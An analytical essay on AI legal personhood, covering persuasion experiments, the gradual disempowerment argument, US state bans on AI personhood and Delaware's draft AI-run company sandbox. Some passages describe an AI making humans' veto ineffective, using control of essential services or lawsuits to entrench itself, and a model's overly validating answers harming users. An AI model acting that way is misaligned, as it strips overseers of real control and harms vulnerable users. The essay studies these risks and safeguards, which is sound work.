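Personhood might affect direct gifts to candidates. Federal law bars companies from giving money to candidates for Congress or the presidency, and an AI with company-like status would probably face the same ban. A human may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election. If the law treated AIs like humans, 1,000 copies of one program could give a candidate $3.5 million. But a single company can already give $3.5 million to a super PAC that supports the same candidate, so personhood would let the money go directly to the candidate without allowing a larger sum.

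### Persuasion

The best evidence that AI doesn't need legal status to influence people comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers published their plans in advance, and 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to.

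The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic |
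|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims, and participants were poor at telling which claims were false.

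In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p, and one with the AI raised it by about 21p.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared within five months. The participants were also paid for their attention, and most voters would not spend 14 minutes chatting with a campaign. An AI that talks to the same people every day might have a more lasting effect, but the experiments didn't test this.

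The models didn't need to be legal persons to do any of this. Whoever ran them needed computing power and a way to reach people, and a political campaign has both. Personhood would add little, except possibly a free-speech claim for the AI itself. Registration might not weaken the persuasion much, since earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. They find the wider consequences hard to predict. Influence could shift to organisations that can afford the best models, or to the firms that build the models and decide what the models will argue for, but cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

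### Advice and essential services

An official may take advice from anyone or anything. She could ask a model whether to support a bill, have it draft the amendments, and follow its advice on how to vote. The vote would still legally be hers. She would resemble Solum's trustee, who signs whatever the program prepares.

Most warnings about this assume that competition pushes officials to rely on AI. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even without competition, a single AI that had to protect human welfare could find it rational to leave people with the formal power to overrule it while making that power ineffective. If so, preserving the veto in law would not be enough to keep people in control, whatever the AI's legal status.

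An AI can also gain influence by running something people depend on. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) gives the example of recommendation systems, which can shape what citizens see and believe before public institutions notice that a story is spreading. Suppose a town hires a company whose AI runs the town's water system, and replacing the AI would take a year. For that year, the council has to be careful about offending the company. Making the AI a legal person would change who signed the contract and leave the council with no owner to ask for a replacement, but the town would depend on the water just as much.

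### Voting and holding office

Legal personhood has never guaranteed political rights. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) points out that children are legal persons but can't vote, and that women once lacked political rights that men had. A statute that let an AI own property and sign contracts would not make it eligible for the US House of Representatives, whose members must have been citizens for seven years.

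Companies can't vote in national elections either, but some can vote in local elections in Delaware. In 2008 the state legislature let Fenwick Island, a beach town with about 400 full-time residents, give a vote to companies, trusts and other "artificial entities" that are registered in Delaware and own property in the town. These entities cast 109 votes in the 2024 council election, or 23% of the total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Science Fiction Come to Life?* (2026). Most of the property-owning entities are family trusts, the mayor told WHYY in *‘The stuff of science fiction’*.

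The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued, arguing that these votes diluted those of humans. Judge Karsnitz dismissed the case in May 2026 in *American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware v. The Town of Fenwick Island* (2026). He began by asking what a "person" is, and accepted the town's principle of one vote for each person or entity. He acknowledged that the idea of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, controlling a small town was frightening, but called it science fiction. The ACLU of Delaware said it would appeal to the state's supreme court. Delaware Public Media's *Should corporations get a vote?* (2026) reports that the ruling sets no statewide precedent, and that a leading Democratic legislator wants to end the practice by amending the state constitution.

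If the developer's LLC bought a house in Fenwick Island, the company could presumably register to vote, and she could let her program decide how it voted. The program would then influence an election without being a person. Conversely, a statute that made the program a person would not automatically give it a vote there, because that right comes from the town's charter, not from personhood in general.

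The Delaware towns also show how people exploit a rule that gives each entity a vote. The city of Newark ended entity voting after a 2018 scandal in which one landowner voted 31 times through separate LLCs. An AI could set up companies faster than he did, but in Fenwick Island it would also need to buy property, and the town has only about 800 homes and businesses. If every AI person could vote without owning property, the number of votes would have no such limit.

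Citizenship would therefore add far more political power than juridical personhood. Alexander and colleagues see a growing consensus that any good reasons for recognising AIs support the fuller kind of personhood, with fundamental rights and membership of society. A legislature that only wanted a convenient way for AIs to trade would have no reason to grant this fuller kind.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

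*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could keep all the votes and still lose their influence over governments, the economy and culture, even if no AI tried to seize power.

Governments serve their citizens partly because of elections, but also because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and join the army. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing recruits.

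AI would make a government less dependent on its citizens. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, of which $80 billion comes from taxes on ordinary workers. If it neglects schools and hospitals and workers' earnings fall by a tenth, it loses $8 billion. If AI companies later pay $90 billion and workers pay $10 billion, the same neglect costs it $1 billion. Strikes would also do less damage, and a government with automated police would not have to worry about officers refusing orders.

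Power can shift to AI without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to a faster one that doesn't, and a country may fear that its rivals will automate their armies first. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of their profits lobbying for rules that let them use more of it. Politicians still win and lose elections, but they increasingly rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean.

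In the milder outcome, people are comfortable but have little say in society's direction. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that such disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way of regaining their influence. Delegating decisions is not enough, because people who delegate can usually still change the rules.

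None of this requires an AI to be a legal person. The software that replaces a tax inspector can belong to the state, and the companies that pay the $90 billion can have ordinary shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues say some AI systems may come to own themselves, but their argument doesn't depend on it. They list limits on AI ownership of assets as a possible remedy, but expect such restrictions would mostly delay the problem. They also don't think ownership guarantees influence, and cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Human shareholders might lose power in the same way.

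### How strong the argument is

No country has yet replaced most of its workers and officials with AI, so the evidence is indirect. The usual comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026) warns that governments living on AI revenue would lose their reason to look after people, and proposes introducing a tax on AI use before that happens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments spend a good deal on their citizens but give them little political power.

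*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) offers Norway as a counterexample, because it is a democracy whose oil profits go into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But it still needs its workers and taxes them heavily, so it doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that didn't need them.

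Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. People who saw their jobs and influence disappearing might organise, strike, vote for new parties or refuse to use AI, and fear of what was coming could lead them to act before the technology was ready. He therefore thinks these scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described.

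Jedlička's objection is a fair criticism of any account in which society slides towards disaster without resistance, but it is less clear that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government with advanced AI could predict and stop protests, and that strikes lose their force when machines can do the work. The objection is therefore strongest in the early years, when employers and armies still need people.

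### Where legal status could still matter

Personhood could make a loss of influence harder to reverse, mainly because an AI could defend its position in its own name.

**Challenging regulation.** Companies often sue to block rules that would cost them money. If Congress banned automated trading, the developer's company could sue, but she might drop the case in return for a licence to run another business. An AI that was a legal person with no owner would decide for itself whether to settle. An ownerless LLC could probably bring the same lawsuit, if the courts recognised it.

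**Resisting seizure.** The US government already has to pay companies for property it takes. If an AI-run company with an owner received $10 million for a data centre, the owner could withdraw the money. If an AI person had the same right, the government would be paying $10 million to the AI whose power it wanted to reduce, and the AI could use it to buy another data centre. Governments could avoid this problem by taxing AI wealth from the start, since taxes don't normally require compensation. But an AI with human-like rights would have more grounds for contesting a tax aimed only at AIs.

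**Becoming a constituency.** Politicians listen to groups they recognise, and personhood would make AIs one of them. AIs already have some support from users. Cheong describes the user backlash when OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2026, after eight lawsuits alleged that the model's overly validating answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. Because those users can vote, AIs could gain political influence through them without voting themselves. Legal recognition might encourage such groups to speak for AIs' interests as well as their own attachments.

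Human-like status could also affect how many seats each state has in Congress. The Constitution divides House seats according to "the whole number of persons in each State", which includes children and others who can't vote. An average House district has about 760,000 people, and one data centre could run more copies of a model than that. Courts would surely resist counting the copies, since companies aren't counted, but a state with many data centres could still argue for it.

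### Whether keeping the vote is enough

Arbel and colleagues propose that governments tax A-corps and share the proceeds, to address both inequality and part of the disempowerment argument. They add that these taxes might do less economic damage than taxes on people, because an AI may have no interest in working less to gain leisure. They rely on politics to address other kinds of disempowerment, since humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI.

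This works better as a defence of A-corps than as a reason to think humans will stay in control, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep the vote but doubt that it will still be effective.

Suppose voters want to ban AI from running the electricity grid. While power companies still employ experienced engineers, the government could enforce the ban at some cost. Fifteen years later, very few engineers might remain, since young people have little reason to train for work they expect AI to do. The ban would then cause blackouts. Voters would have the same legal power as before, but a party that promised the ban would probably lose. The persuasion experiments suggest that AI systems might also be among those explaining the risks of a ban to voters.

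Redistribution has a similar weakness. If people lived mainly on payments funded by AI profits, the government could cut off their income, and they would have no wages to fall back on and few taxes to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to fix the economy makes everyone more dependent on the state staying responsive to its citizens. The payments would still be far better than poverty, and a government that wanted to end them would have to face an election.

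*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more pessimistic. It calls the hope that democratic accountability will restrain AI a "democracy fallacy", arguing that modern democracies were never meant to hold economic power to account. That argument is too sweeping, because elected governments have broken up monopolies, taxed large fortunes and limited working hours, often against fierce opposition from owners. But those governments needed workers' labour as well as their votes, so this history doesn't show what votes could achieve alone.

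Arbel and colleagues' remedies are therefore most credible if voters adopt them early. A size limit in the first A-corp statute would bind companies while they were small and people could still do the companies' work. A government that waited would have to take property from rich companies with good lawyers, and might depend on those companies for essential services during the court case.

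## What bans on AI personhood leave open

Some US legislatures have acted while AI-run companies are still small, but most of their measures only prevent an AI from being a legal person and would not limit what those companies may own or do. Bills in Ohio and Missouri would also stop an AI from owning property or managing a company, but neither state has enacted one.

### What the laws and bills forbid

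Idaho passed the first ban in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) quotes both laws. Idaho's law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant legal personhood to AI, weather, plants or astronomical objects, or to recognise it in them. Neither law changes the status of companies. North Dakota reportedly has a ban too, although Kalantry names only Idaho and Utah.

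Oklahoma's HB 3546 resembled the Idaho law. It was awaiting floor debate in April 2026, the last status recorded in LegiList's *HB 3546*. According to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), the state passed hardly any AI rules that year, and the bill's sponsor hopes to bring back some of his ideas.

Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* and Missouri state senator Mike Moon's *Senate Bill No. 859* go further and share most of their wording. Both would bar an AI from owning property or serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company, and would void any such appointment. They would also bar an AI from marrying, which would close the route to inheritance that Cheong described.

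| Measure | What an AI could not do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | Be a person | Law |
| Utah, 2024 | Be a person | Law |
| North Dakota | Be a person | Reportedly law |
| Oklahoma HB 3546 | Be a person | Failed to pass in 2026 |
| Washington HB 2029 and South Carolina H 3796 | Be a person | Proposals in 2025 |
| Kentucky | Be a person, or shield anyone from criminal liability | Planned for the 2027 session |
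| Ohio HB 469 | Be a person, own property or manage a company | In a House committee in April 2026 |
| Missouri SB 859, SB 1012, and HBs 1746 and 1769 | Be a person, own property or manage a company | None passed in 2026 |

### Why legislators want them

Sponsors of these bans talk mostly about who should be blamed when AI causes harm. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, Representative Cody Maynard argues that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and worries that companies could blame a self-driving car's crash on its software. Representative Thaddeus Claggett wants Ohio's courts to blame "the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", as Evans reports in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). Both men are Republicans, but Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, also wants to stop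 people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

A company can't pass its legal liability to an AI today, because nobody can sue an AI. The bans therefore guard against a future statute or court ruling that would change this. Kalantry describes a more direct approach in California, where a law stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that their AI acted autonomously. This addresses blame-shifting without having to define a person.

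AI wealth hardly comes up. Tammy Nichols, an Idaho legislator, came closest to raising it in an email to Kalantry, in which she said she feared legal confusion if machines had the same standing as humans or companies "in courts and contracts".

Kalantry read the legislative history in Idaho and Utah, corresponded with Nichols, and interviewed the Utah representative Walt Brooks. She concludes that legislators used genetics as their test of personhood. The same states treat embryos as people because they are genetically human, and deny personhood to AI because it isn't. She objects that this test can't explain why companies, which both laws exempt, are legal persons.

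Two legislators are a small sample, and others may have voted the same way for different reasons. But her finding would help explain why the bans are so narrow, because a legislator who asks whether an AI is human has no particular reason to ask what it could do through a company.

Kalantry also opposes AI personhood for now, but her reason is closer to the sponsors'. Like Chesterman, she worries that victims would have to sue an AI with little money instead of its developer. A statute could avoid this by keeping the developer liable.

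### The bans and the four arrangements

The developer's $40,000 could be in any of the four arrangements, and each prohibition affects them differently.

| Prohibition | AI as a human's tool | AI-run company with an owner | Ownerless LLC run by an AI | AI itself as a legal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI may not be a person | Allowed | Allowed | Not affected | Forbidden |
| An AI may not own property | Allowed | Allowed | Probably not affected, because the LLC owns everything | Allowed, but of little economic use |
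| An AI may not manage a company | Allowed | Allowed if a human holds the post | Probably forbidden, unless a human holds the post | Allowed, but the AI could not manage a company |

A law that simply bans AI personhood would prohibit only the last arrangement. It would allow A-corps, and a court that rejected an ownerless LLC would have to rely on company law rather than on the ban.

Such a ban should still stop a state's judges from extending personhood to AI by analogy, which Ehrett thought lawyers could plausibly ask them to do. Utah's law also forbids its government bodies to recognise AI personhood, which could matter if another country made AIs legal persons. But a later legislature could repeal a ban in the same bill that made AIs persons, and a state statute can't decide what rights the US Constitution protects.

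Some of the wording could also make AI harder to restrain. Ohio's bill would void "any attempt to hold an AI system liable", and Utah defines legal personhood to include obligations as well as rights. Either provision could get in the way of a law that gave AI agents duties without rights, although a legislature could write an exception.

**Property.** Moon's bill would attribute whatever an AI generates or manages to the humans or "legally recognized organizations" responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. If only the program held the key to a wallet, the rule would probably change nothing, since the developer would still own the money but couldn't spend it.

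If an ownerless LLC operated the program, the LLC could be the responsible organisation and keep the money. Both the Ohio and Missouri bills define an AI's "owner" to include any company that controls or operates it. The LLC would therefore own the program that ran it, and no human would need to own or run either one.

The rule might also cause disputes between companies if one developed the model, another deployed it, and a third operates it. If all three claimed the profits, a judge would have to choose between them without guidance from either bill.

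A ban on AI managers would be the greatest threat to the ownerless LLC. Bayern's operating agreement doesn't appoint the program to a post, but a court could easily decide that the program has a "similar role" and treat the arrangement as void. The LLC would then have no members and no manager, and someone would probably have to wind it up.

The same ban would have little effect on a company with an owner, because the developer could make herself the manager and let the program choose every trade.

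A second Missouri bill, SB 1012, at first addressed this. The *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012* would have denied AI "final decision-making authority" over matters requiring fiduciary judgment (the judgment of someone who must act in another's interests). Those matters included corporate governance and the approval of material transactions. An operating agreement that bound the LLC to the program's decisions would have broken this rule even if a human held the title of manager.

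The version the Senate passed was narrower. According to the Missouri Committee on Legislative Research's *Fiscal Note* (2026), it barred AI only from being a chief executive, director or owner, or from holding a similar post with final authority. An AI could presumably have held a lesser post under a human boss. The ban also covered state agencies, so an AI couldn't have run a department. An official who ran one could still have followed an AI's advice.

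### What businesses objected to

Business groups in Missouri objected mainly to the risk of lawsuits. In KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations*, Jared Hankinson of the state's chamber of commerce argues that unclear definitions in Moon's bill could invite litigation against developers and deter them from investing in the state. NetChoice, a trade association, makes a similar case against the other bill in *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026). It fears that a company that fixed a security flaw in a model could become liable for unforeseeable consequences, but it does not object to the ban on personhood.

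The votes also suggest that SB 1012 failed for reasons other than its ban on AI personhood. The House Committee on Emerging Issues voted 10 to 0 for two House bills that contained the same prohibitions on personhood, property and management, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*. The committee voted unanimously against SB 1012 on May 12, 2026, six days after the Senate passed it. SB 1012 also regulated chatbots and political advertising, and the Columbia Missourian reports complaints about unrelated mandates and drafting errors. A shorter bill might have done better, although the House bills didn't become law either.

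NetChoice complained about liability in its testimony but didn't mention a provision, added by the Senate, that nothing in the part of the bill on AI's legal status would create or expand civil liability. The provision weakens NetChoice's complaint, but it also meant that this part of the bill would have done little to help injured people sue.

The objection to unclear definitions is stronger, especially against a ban on AI managers. Ohio's bill defines AI so broadly that it would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation, Cory Scott of Cleveland State University told Evans. That breadth does no harm in a personhood ban, since nobody wants personhood for such software. But a shop that lets simple software approve refunds or reorder stock might wonder whether the software has a "similar role" to a manager's. The Missouri House bills instead use a definition of AI from federal law.

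### Companies formed elsewhere

If Missouri enacted Moon's bill, the developer could form her LLC in a state that allowed AI managers and then do business in Missouri. Under the internal affairs doctrine, a Missouri court might have to accept the AI as manager. Delaware may soon be such a state, since it is considering a type of company designed for an AI to run. A company from another country might avoid the ban in the same way.

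Moon's bill would apply to "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity", which a judge could read as including companies from outside Missouri. But the bill contains no clear statement that it overrides the doctrine. If Missouri tried to control the management of every company with customers there, it could expect a constitutional challenge.

The developer might avoid the question by having her Missouri LLC appoint an out-of-state LLC as its manager, since one company can manage another. An AI could then run the second LLC. The formal manager would still be a legal person, as Missouri required.

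A state has more control over what companies do within its borders. Missouri could require every company that does business there, including those formed elsewhere, to name a human who can stop its AI. It could also hold the company liable for harm to people in Missouri. Moon's bill goes further and lets courts hold a parent company liable if it deliberately gave an AI subsidiary too little money to pay for the damage it might do. This would help victims when an owner splits a business into many companies with little money. But courts often decide an owner's liability under the law of the state where the company was formed, so this rule might not reach out-of-state companies either.

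The federal government may also interfere. KBIA reports that President Trump launched a task force in December 2025 to sue states over their AI laws. Moon thinks his bill is compatible with Trump's wishes.

### What human approval would have to mean

The easiest way around a ban on AI managers is to give the post to a human who does whatever the AI recommends. To prevent this, the law would have to require the human to make real decisions.

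The Missouri House of Representatives' *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769* sets a weak standard for oversight. A company could show proper oversight by following risk-management standards based on a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Such procedures are useful, but a company could follow them and still employ a manager who never questioned a trade.

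SB 1012's rules for licensed professionals were a better model. Professionals could use AI, but they had to exercise "independent professional judgment" and keep final authority over each decision, and they faced discipline if they didn't. A similar rule for company managers would make it unlawful to approve an AI's decisions without thinking about them.

Nobody could apply that rule to every small decision. If the developer's program made 2,000 trades a day, reviewing each for one minute would take her more than 33 hours. She could instead spend half an hour on each of the ten largest, or five hours in total, and set limits for the rest. The Senate committee's reference to "material transactions" fits this approach, but someone would have to define "material" so that the program couldn't avoid review by splitting one large trade into a thousand small ones.

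The human would also need to be able to refuse safely. An AI-controlled LLC might replace her for refusing, as LoPucki described for nominee directors, so the law could allow only another human to dismiss her. It could also make her personally liable for careless approvals and forbid the company from covering her losses. Otherwise, she might have the same reason to do nothing as Häusermann's Swiss director.

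Courts would need evidence of what the person overseeing the program did. The Senate committee's bill required "documented" oversight, and records could show what she read, how long she took and how often she rejected a proposal. A high approval rate would be weak evidence of careless review, because a good program makes few proposals worth rejecting. Before any money moved, an auditor could include a few obviously bad trades among the proposals to see whether she noticed them.

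An LLC with no owner could hire a careful human manager, obey the ban and keep reinvesting its profits. A legislature that wanted to stop this would have to require that every company ultimately have a human owner, or that a human control every AI, as Hoel and Aguirre recommend. Officials would still have to check that the named human was really in control.

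## Delaware's proposed company run by an AI agent

Delaware is considering a type of company that an AI must manage, called the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), while legislators in Ohio and Missouri want to stop AI from managing companies. The AIC would come closer than anything so far to testing in practice what difference legal status makes, although the legal person would be the company and not the AI.

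The plan began with a joint resolution in July 2025, which created only "a pathway to an AI Sandbox", according to the Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025). In a regulatory sandbox, officials let a few businesses try something new under supervision, often with exemptions from some rules. By the end of 2025, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) had a subcommittee working on a sandbox to test AI agents in corporate governance. The resulting draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated June 2. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a Canadian law firm's commentary published on November 30, says the bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027, so its terms may still change.

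### An owner who has to stay

An AIC has exactly one member, who can be an individual or a Delaware company, partnership or statutory trust. The member chooses the AI agent that manages the business, and can retrain it, replace it or close the company at any time. The member can also take out profits as long as enough capital remains.

An AIC dissolves if it loses its member, for example because she dies or goes bankrupt, and the operating agreement can't change this. Bayern's plan for an LLC, in which the founder resigns and the program carries on, would therefore fail in an AIC.

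This rule may have a gap. The developer could form an LLC, make it the member of her AIC, and then give the LLC to the AIC. The two would own each other, like Bayern's pair of LLCs, and no human would own either. The June draft forbids an AIC to be the member of an AIC, but doesn't mention an LLC that an AIC owns. Officials could reject this arrangement, and legislators could rule it out by requiring a human at the top of the chain of ownership.

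The AI runs the business and is legally the company's agent, a role the law has so far reserved for persons. The draft therefore counts an AI agent as a "person", but only where it refers to the manager. This limited formal recognition gives the AI duties and almost no rights. For instance, the operating agreement binds the AI, but only the company and the member can enforce it.

News reports have made the AI's position sound stronger than it is under the draft. WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* says the agent could own assets and file lawsuits, but under the draft the company owns the assets, and only the member may sue to enforce the company's rights. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), the plan's best-known supporters, also write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", which the June text doesn't appear to allow.

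Suing over what software does has long been difficult because many laws depend on what a defendant knew or intended. The draft does more to address this. It presumes that the AI and its company know any fact the AI has retained or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the AI intended its actions and any consequences that a prudent person would have foreseen. Suppose the developer's program sells a business software with a security flaw that the program had recorded in its notes. The buyer could rely on the presumption that the program knew about the flaw unless the AIC rebutted it.

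This would help claimants, but "can derive" could be read very broadly. A capable model could perhaps work out from public accounts that a supplier was about to fail, so the phrase might cover that fact even if the model never analysed them. Fasken considers it uncertain how the presumptions would work in practice.

### How much the member could lose

The member of an AIC has limited liability, as the owner of an LLC does, but must keep the company "adequately capitalized". The company must have enough capital for what it does and be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or securities that are nearly as safe. Liabilities include contingent ones, such as what the company would owe if it lost a lawsuit. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft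 gives no figure.

Suppose the minimum is $25,000, and the developer's AIC has $40,000 in cash and owes $10,000. It needs assets of more than $35,000, so the member could withdraw a little less than $5,000.

If the AIC was adequately capitalized when it caused harm, a court couldn't hold its member liable solely because the AIC was the member's instrument or agent. Claimants use such arguments to get past limited liability, so an AIC's member would have more protection here than an LLC's member. The AIC's member would have less protection in other ways. The protection wouldn't cover fraud or a "willful" violation of law, which the draft defines to include violations the person should have known about. The member would also be liable for allowing business that the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. Other laws could still make the member liable for their own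 conduct, such as designing the program carelessly.

Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would provide the intended protection. The draft gives good reason for doubt because it requires the member to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized" and lets creditors enforce this duty. Suppose a customer wins a $1 million judgment against the developer's AIC. Its liabilities rise to $1,010,000, so it needs more than $1,035,000 in assets, but it has only $40,000. Read literally, the draft obliges the member to put in $995,000, whereas the owner of an ordinary LLC would owe nothing.

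But the draft also says that the member isn't liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", so a judge would have to decide which provision prevails. If the member must add money, victims could collect far more than the company's own capital, and an owner would gain much less by splitting a business into many small entities. If limited liability prevails, victims could be left with little more than the minimum capital.

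The member may also have no money. If the developer makes an LLC the member, creditors can demand the $995,000 from that LLC but ordinarily not from her. Applicants to the sandbox must prove that they themselves are adequately capitalized, but the draft doesn't clearly require them to remain so. The draft permits insurance but doesn't require it. Fasken raises the possibility of requiring insurance or a guarantee from the parent company.

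### Inside the sandbox

At first, nobody could form an AIC without the approval of a committee with ten voting members. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the other members would be the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the AI Commission, four people appointed by the governor and two appointed by the Secretary. Decisions would need six votes, so the Secretary and the six appointees could approve a company even if the other three objected.

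Only entities formed in Delaware could apply, so the developer would need a Delaware LLC to serve as the company's member. Her application would have to describe the risks to customers and the public and include plans for testing and for closing the business. An official would review it within ten business days, and the committee would normally decide within 30 days of filing. Neither a rejected applicant nor a worried neighbour could appeal the decision.

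Applicants would also have to swear that they have the "technical and operational ability to terminate" their AI agent. This is sensible, but the draft doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that ability before the agent starts work.

The committee could exempt a company from state laws, regulations and licences if the responsible agency agreed. Criminal and consumer-protection laws would still apply, and injured people could still sue for damages. The June draft bans AICs from banking but mentions no other financial services, so it wouldn't automatically exclude a program that trades cryptocurrency, although Delaware Public Media has described the ban as covering financial services.

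An AIC in the sandbox could do business only with other entities. The developer's program could sell data to a company, but it couldn't sell its small programs to private customers. This would protect consumers from bad deals but wouldn't protect bystanders, since an AIC making deliveries for a shop could still run over a pedestrian.

Before a deal, the AIC would have to disclose who its member is, that the member has liability protection, that the state doesn't endorse the test, when the test ends and where to complain. The AI would have to keep a signed record of every action it takes, and the member would have to document their own actions. The member would keep all the business's records of the test, including the AI's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the test ends, and show them to officials on request.

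The June draft omits some useful safeguards that people have described. State Representative Krista Griffith, a member of the subcommittee, said an attorney would review the logs, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Fasken describes limits encoded in the AI, which the AI would have to check before acting.

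Each test could last up to 24 months, and the sandbox would close after 30 months. The Secretary of State could suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved without waiting for a court, for instance if she had reasonable grounds to believe it was breaking the law or working outside its approved purpose.

### The argument for an official form

Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that turns laws and regulations into software. Building on his earlier point about giving plaintiffs an entity to sue, he and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argue that a legal form makes an AI's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable". They don't expect a ban to work. Without an accountable home in the United States, they write, AI-run commerce will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. They add that people also objected to the public benefit corporation, a type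 of company with a social purpose, before it became common.

Spotlight Delaware reports that Patrick Callahan, the subcommittee's chair, told the group in June that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to trading platforms. He also said no party was clearly accountable when agents' transactions went wrong. Agents are trading, but his claim about accountability is too broad, because an agent's deals usually bind the customer or company behind it.

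The argument that businesses would move offshore is a good one against a total ban, but it is weaker support for the AIC. Delaware hasn't banned AI-run LLCs, so a business that wants to be based in the United States already can be. The AIC wouldn't attract businesses that want to hide, because they have no reason to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

The bill's main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join would be a liability shield like that of any LLC. But businesses can already get that shield by forming an ordinary LLC, without an application or minimum capital. They would have more reason to join if they wanted clear legal authority for an AI to manage the company, exemptions from other rules, or the extra protection against claims that the company is merely its owner's instrument.

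### The critics of the liability shield

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the plan "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability", WHYY reports. Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state was trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield" without a well-developed reason for it, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Frank Burns, a Delaware legislator, thinks the liability protection will encourage people to use riskier models, Delaware Public Media reports.

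Whether the liability shield is too generous depends on the minimum capital and how strong the member's duty to add more is, and the draft leaves both open. If the minimum were $25,000 and members had no duty to pay after a loss, Baker and Burns would be right that the shield is too generous for any business that could do serious damage. If courts enforced the duty against members with money, the AIC would be harsher on owners than the LLC, and few people might want one.

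Hoffman's objection is harder to answer, because Patibanda-Sanchez could define who is liable by applying the draft's presumptions about knowledge and intent to existing AI-run LLCs, without creating a new type of company.

Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia says there is no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies might do, and little detail about which companies the state would admit. Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He conceded that the question was fair but said he didn't believe a company would do that in practice. Under the draft, Delaware's main safeguard against such a proposal would be the committee's judgment.

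Other critics say that fear of damages is only part of what makes human managers behave well. Fasken mentions their reputations, jobs and consciences, the risk of prosecution, and directors' duties to the company. The AIC removes those managers from daily business. The draft gives the member duties of loyalty and care to the AIC, but requires the AI only to follow the operating agreement and the statute. A member who reads the records could take the place of a careful director, but the draft doesn't require the member to read them.

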